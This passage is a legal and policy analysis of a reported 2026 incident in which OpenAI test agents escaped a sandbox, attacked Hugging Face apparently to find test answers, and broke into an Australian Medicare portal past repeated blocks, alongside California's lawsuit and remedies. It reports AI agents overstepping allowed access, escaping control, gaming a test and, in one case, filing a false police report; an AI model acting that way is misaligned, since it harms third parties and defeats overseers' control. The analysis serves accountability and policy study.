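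Some researchers think AI differs too much from these industries for comparisons to be useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. These differences undermine most of the conditions that helped INPO.

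Hatz replies that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, because it can show why a policy would not work for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more optimistic in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They studied aviation and nuclear power and argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' own expertise, but they address recommendations to national regulators as well as industry bodies.

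The critics are right that copying INPO would not be enough, but some of its methods suit AI better than others. Developers all gain from learning how another company's model escaped its controls or how thieves got into that company's systems, so they have a reason to tell one another about incidents and inspect one another's security. But rivals may gain when a developer keeps a promise to pause, so the European car agreement is a better guide to that kind of promise than INPO. Carmakers faced a penalty for missing their targets only after the law set a target for each company.

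## The Hugging Face attack as a test of protection for third parties

The AI industry had no equivalent of INPO in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most of the outside response came from Hugging Face and state prosecutors.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that Hugging Face logged about 17,600 hostile actions, and that California puts the number of attacking agents at roughly 700.

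OpenAI had assured the public that it watched its models closely and tested them securely, but California alleges that it did not. That would be a breach of stated safeguards, since OpenAI had not formally withdrawn a commitment before the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI failed to put in place the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for.

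| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | An OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian government health portal |
| July 9–13 | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 3 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the Australian break-in |
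| September 10 | OpenAI emails the Australian agency |
| September 30 | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

### Who found the attack and who had to hear about it

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face also told the FBI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

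OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the attack to California, because it fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. If OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta could not penalize it for failing to do so.

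California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company in Hugging Face's position can have a legal duty to warn people even though the developer whose models broke in has none. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought there was more work to do.

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and fourteen attorneys general from other states, all of them Republicans, wrote to Sam Altman on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. The letter cannot compel OpenAI to stop the tests, but a court could later penalize the company for destroying records after receiving it.

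If OpenAI had stopped the tests, it would have known less about models it was about to release, because it uses the tests to find out whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode was unimpressed that OpenAI could not rule out a repeat. He compared the attack to a food-poisoning outbreak in which the suspected lettuce supplier pulled its product while federal officials investigated.

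### California's investigation and its two claims

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and issued the subpoena at the end of the month. He alleges that OpenAI answered with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). He also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

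During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as referring to "80 known incidents". OpenAI reported these cases itself, and nobody has confirmed that all of them were cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out.

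California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls as defendants. Its first page cites two older laws, but not SB 53 or his 2025 memorandum with OpenAI.

| | Public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive |
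| Whether it needs a broken promise | No | Only for the deception claim |
| What a court can order | An end to the danger, which can include paying to remove it | A change of conduct, return of money, surrender of profits, and penalties |

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework whether or not an incident is reportable, so it might have supported a claim about missing monitoring. But a court would have had to decide exactly what the framework required, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The older laws let Bonta avoid that argument. He could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that violates another law can count as unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law.

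### Public nuisance

A public nuisance harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory pollutes a town's air. California courts decide whether such an interference is unreasonable by weighing its harm against the social value of the conduct. IBTimes UK reports that the state considers the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users greater than the value of unsafe testing.

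OpenAI could argue that measuring a model's hacking ability is a safety precaution, and that switching off the filters was the only way to get an accurate result. That is a good reason to run the test, but it does little to justify how OpenAI ran it. If a properly isolated environment would have produced the same measurement, the court should weigh the harm against what OpenAI saved by not building one.

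The state may have more trouble showing that the harm is substantial. Only a limited number of organizations are known to have been broken into, and most internet users have so far faced only a risk. Courts also disagree about how broadly nuisance law should apply. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had extended the law too far.

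If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better or monitor them continuously. OpenAI could not escape such an order by rewriting its framework, and the state would not have to wait for a catastrophe to obtain one. A public nuisance suit could therefore protect third parties even after a developer drops a safety commitment. However, the judge would have to write technical requirements, and someone would have to check that OpenAI obeyed them.

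### Unfair and fraudulent business practices

The state, like the FTC, does not have to prove intent to win on deception. It also does not have to show that a particular customer believed OpenAI. The state also claims that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI has a better defense against this claim, because computer crime laws usually punish people who break in knowingly, and no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state could still call the practice unfair without proving a crime.

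The maximum penalty is $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, which looks tiny beside SB 53's $1 million. The total depends on what a court counts:

| If each of these is one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Hostile actions against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |

A court could also base penalties on the number of misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of thousands of deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh implants. Under this approach, a developer that repeats a false assurance to many people risks a far larger penalty than one that makes it once.

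Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. This remedy addresses the problem of externalities most directly, because it could take away what a developer gained by skipping a safeguard. But the state would have to separate the profit that OpenAI made by testing unsafely from the profit it would have made anyway, and some of the models in the July test were not yet on sale.

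### OpenAI's own words and who should pay for protection

Bonta relies on two kinds of statement by OpenAI. The first is its assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments, which he calls misleading to customers and the public. A court might dismiss a word like "robust" as vague promotion. The second is a promise of constant oversight, which he alleges OpenAI also made. A court could much more easily check that promise against the fact that Hugging Face discovered the attack first. KPBS reports that OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

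The other kind is OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which it has made for nearly a decade. Bonta uses them to argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites research OpenAI published that autumn, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The warnings and research are fair evidence of what the company knew, but using them this way gives developers another reason to disclose less. A duty to report incidents would reduce that problem, because developers would then also be penalized for keeping quiet.

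Bonta also writes that people and organizations that use the internet "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Some had already had to take such steps. EconoTimes reports that the state alleges OpenAI agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May and June, and made roughly 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki. RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages.

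OpenAI's leaders have described the division of responsibility differently. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once wrote that society should build "AI resilience", the ability of institutions and individuals to withstand and recover from disruption. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads and seat belts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Websites do need defenses against human hackers whatever OpenAI does. But the comparison suits products in general use better than experiments that should never have reached the public, because OpenAI can isolate one test environment far more cheaply than every website can prepare for an escape from it.

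OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the allegations when California sued.

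OpenAI is right that others have the same problem. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers control test models mainly with other AI systems or with instructions to the model. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They cite, among other incidents, an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. A widespread failure does not excuse OpenAI, but it is a good reason to apply any new testing requirements to its rivals too.

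The nonprofits are seeking a court order, not money. The law still requires them to have lost money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court made that requirement easier for organizations to meet by counting the staff time a doctors' association had spent responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits' suit could therefore give outsiders a way to challenge a developer when no attorney general will.

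### The Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The company had asked it to research public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. The agent got past repeated blocks and read public and non-public files. It also created a small test file on the server, according to an OpenAI email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

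Australia learned of the break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to notice it, on August 11, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It then took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a covered incident, but the report would have gone to officials in California.

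OpenAI sent its message to a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Australia is partly to blame. Its minister for the public service admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day, and the government is investigating why its systems missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

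OpenAI's new disclosure procedure does not clearly solve the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. OpenAI has a good reason to delay publishing the details, since other attackers could use them before the victim repairs its system. But this does not justify delaying a private warning to the victim, who needs the time to make the repair.

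Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Altman, who reportedly conceded that the company's procedures were not good enough. A small foreign business would be unlikely to reach Altman directly. Albanese's government also set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether Australian law needed to change, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Bonta's suit includes the Australian break-in, so an American court may consider harm done abroad, but any penalties would go to government in California.

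### What the victims obtained

Hugging Face received no useful warning, since it found the attackers itself. OpenAI then worked with the company on a fuller account of the attack. Services Australia got its warning late, but OpenAI offered technical evidence and a briefing, and the agency confirmed the flaw and strengthened the portal. In both cases the victims' own staff did much of the repair work.

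California's suit is unlikely to compensate third parties such as Hugging Face. KPBS reported that the state was asking for damages, but the title of the complaint lists only orders, penalties and other equitable relief, and equitable relief generally excludes damages. Courts can order a company to return money it took, but Hugging Face's likely losses are staff time and repair costs, which OpenAI never received.

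Hugging Face could bring its own claim for negligence, though courts often reject claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court barred businesses near Los Angeles from recovering income they lost because of a huge gas leak. Federal hacking law also lets some victims sue, but they generally have to show that the access was intentional. A company that depends on AI developers for its business may prefer to settle privately.

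The steps that Pusateri listed in November include neither compensation nor a role for victims in later testing. OpenAI may have agreed to something privately. Publicly, it promised to isolate tests better and intervene faster, but it still decides when those measures are good enough.

A court order or settlement could give outsiders more influence by requiring OpenAI to warn any affected organization within a few days of discovering a break-in, pay for the repairs, and get an independent inspector's approval of the test environment before resuming similar tests. Bonta would negotiate those terms on the public's behalf. Hugging Face and Services Australia would have no right to reject them because they are not parties to his suit.
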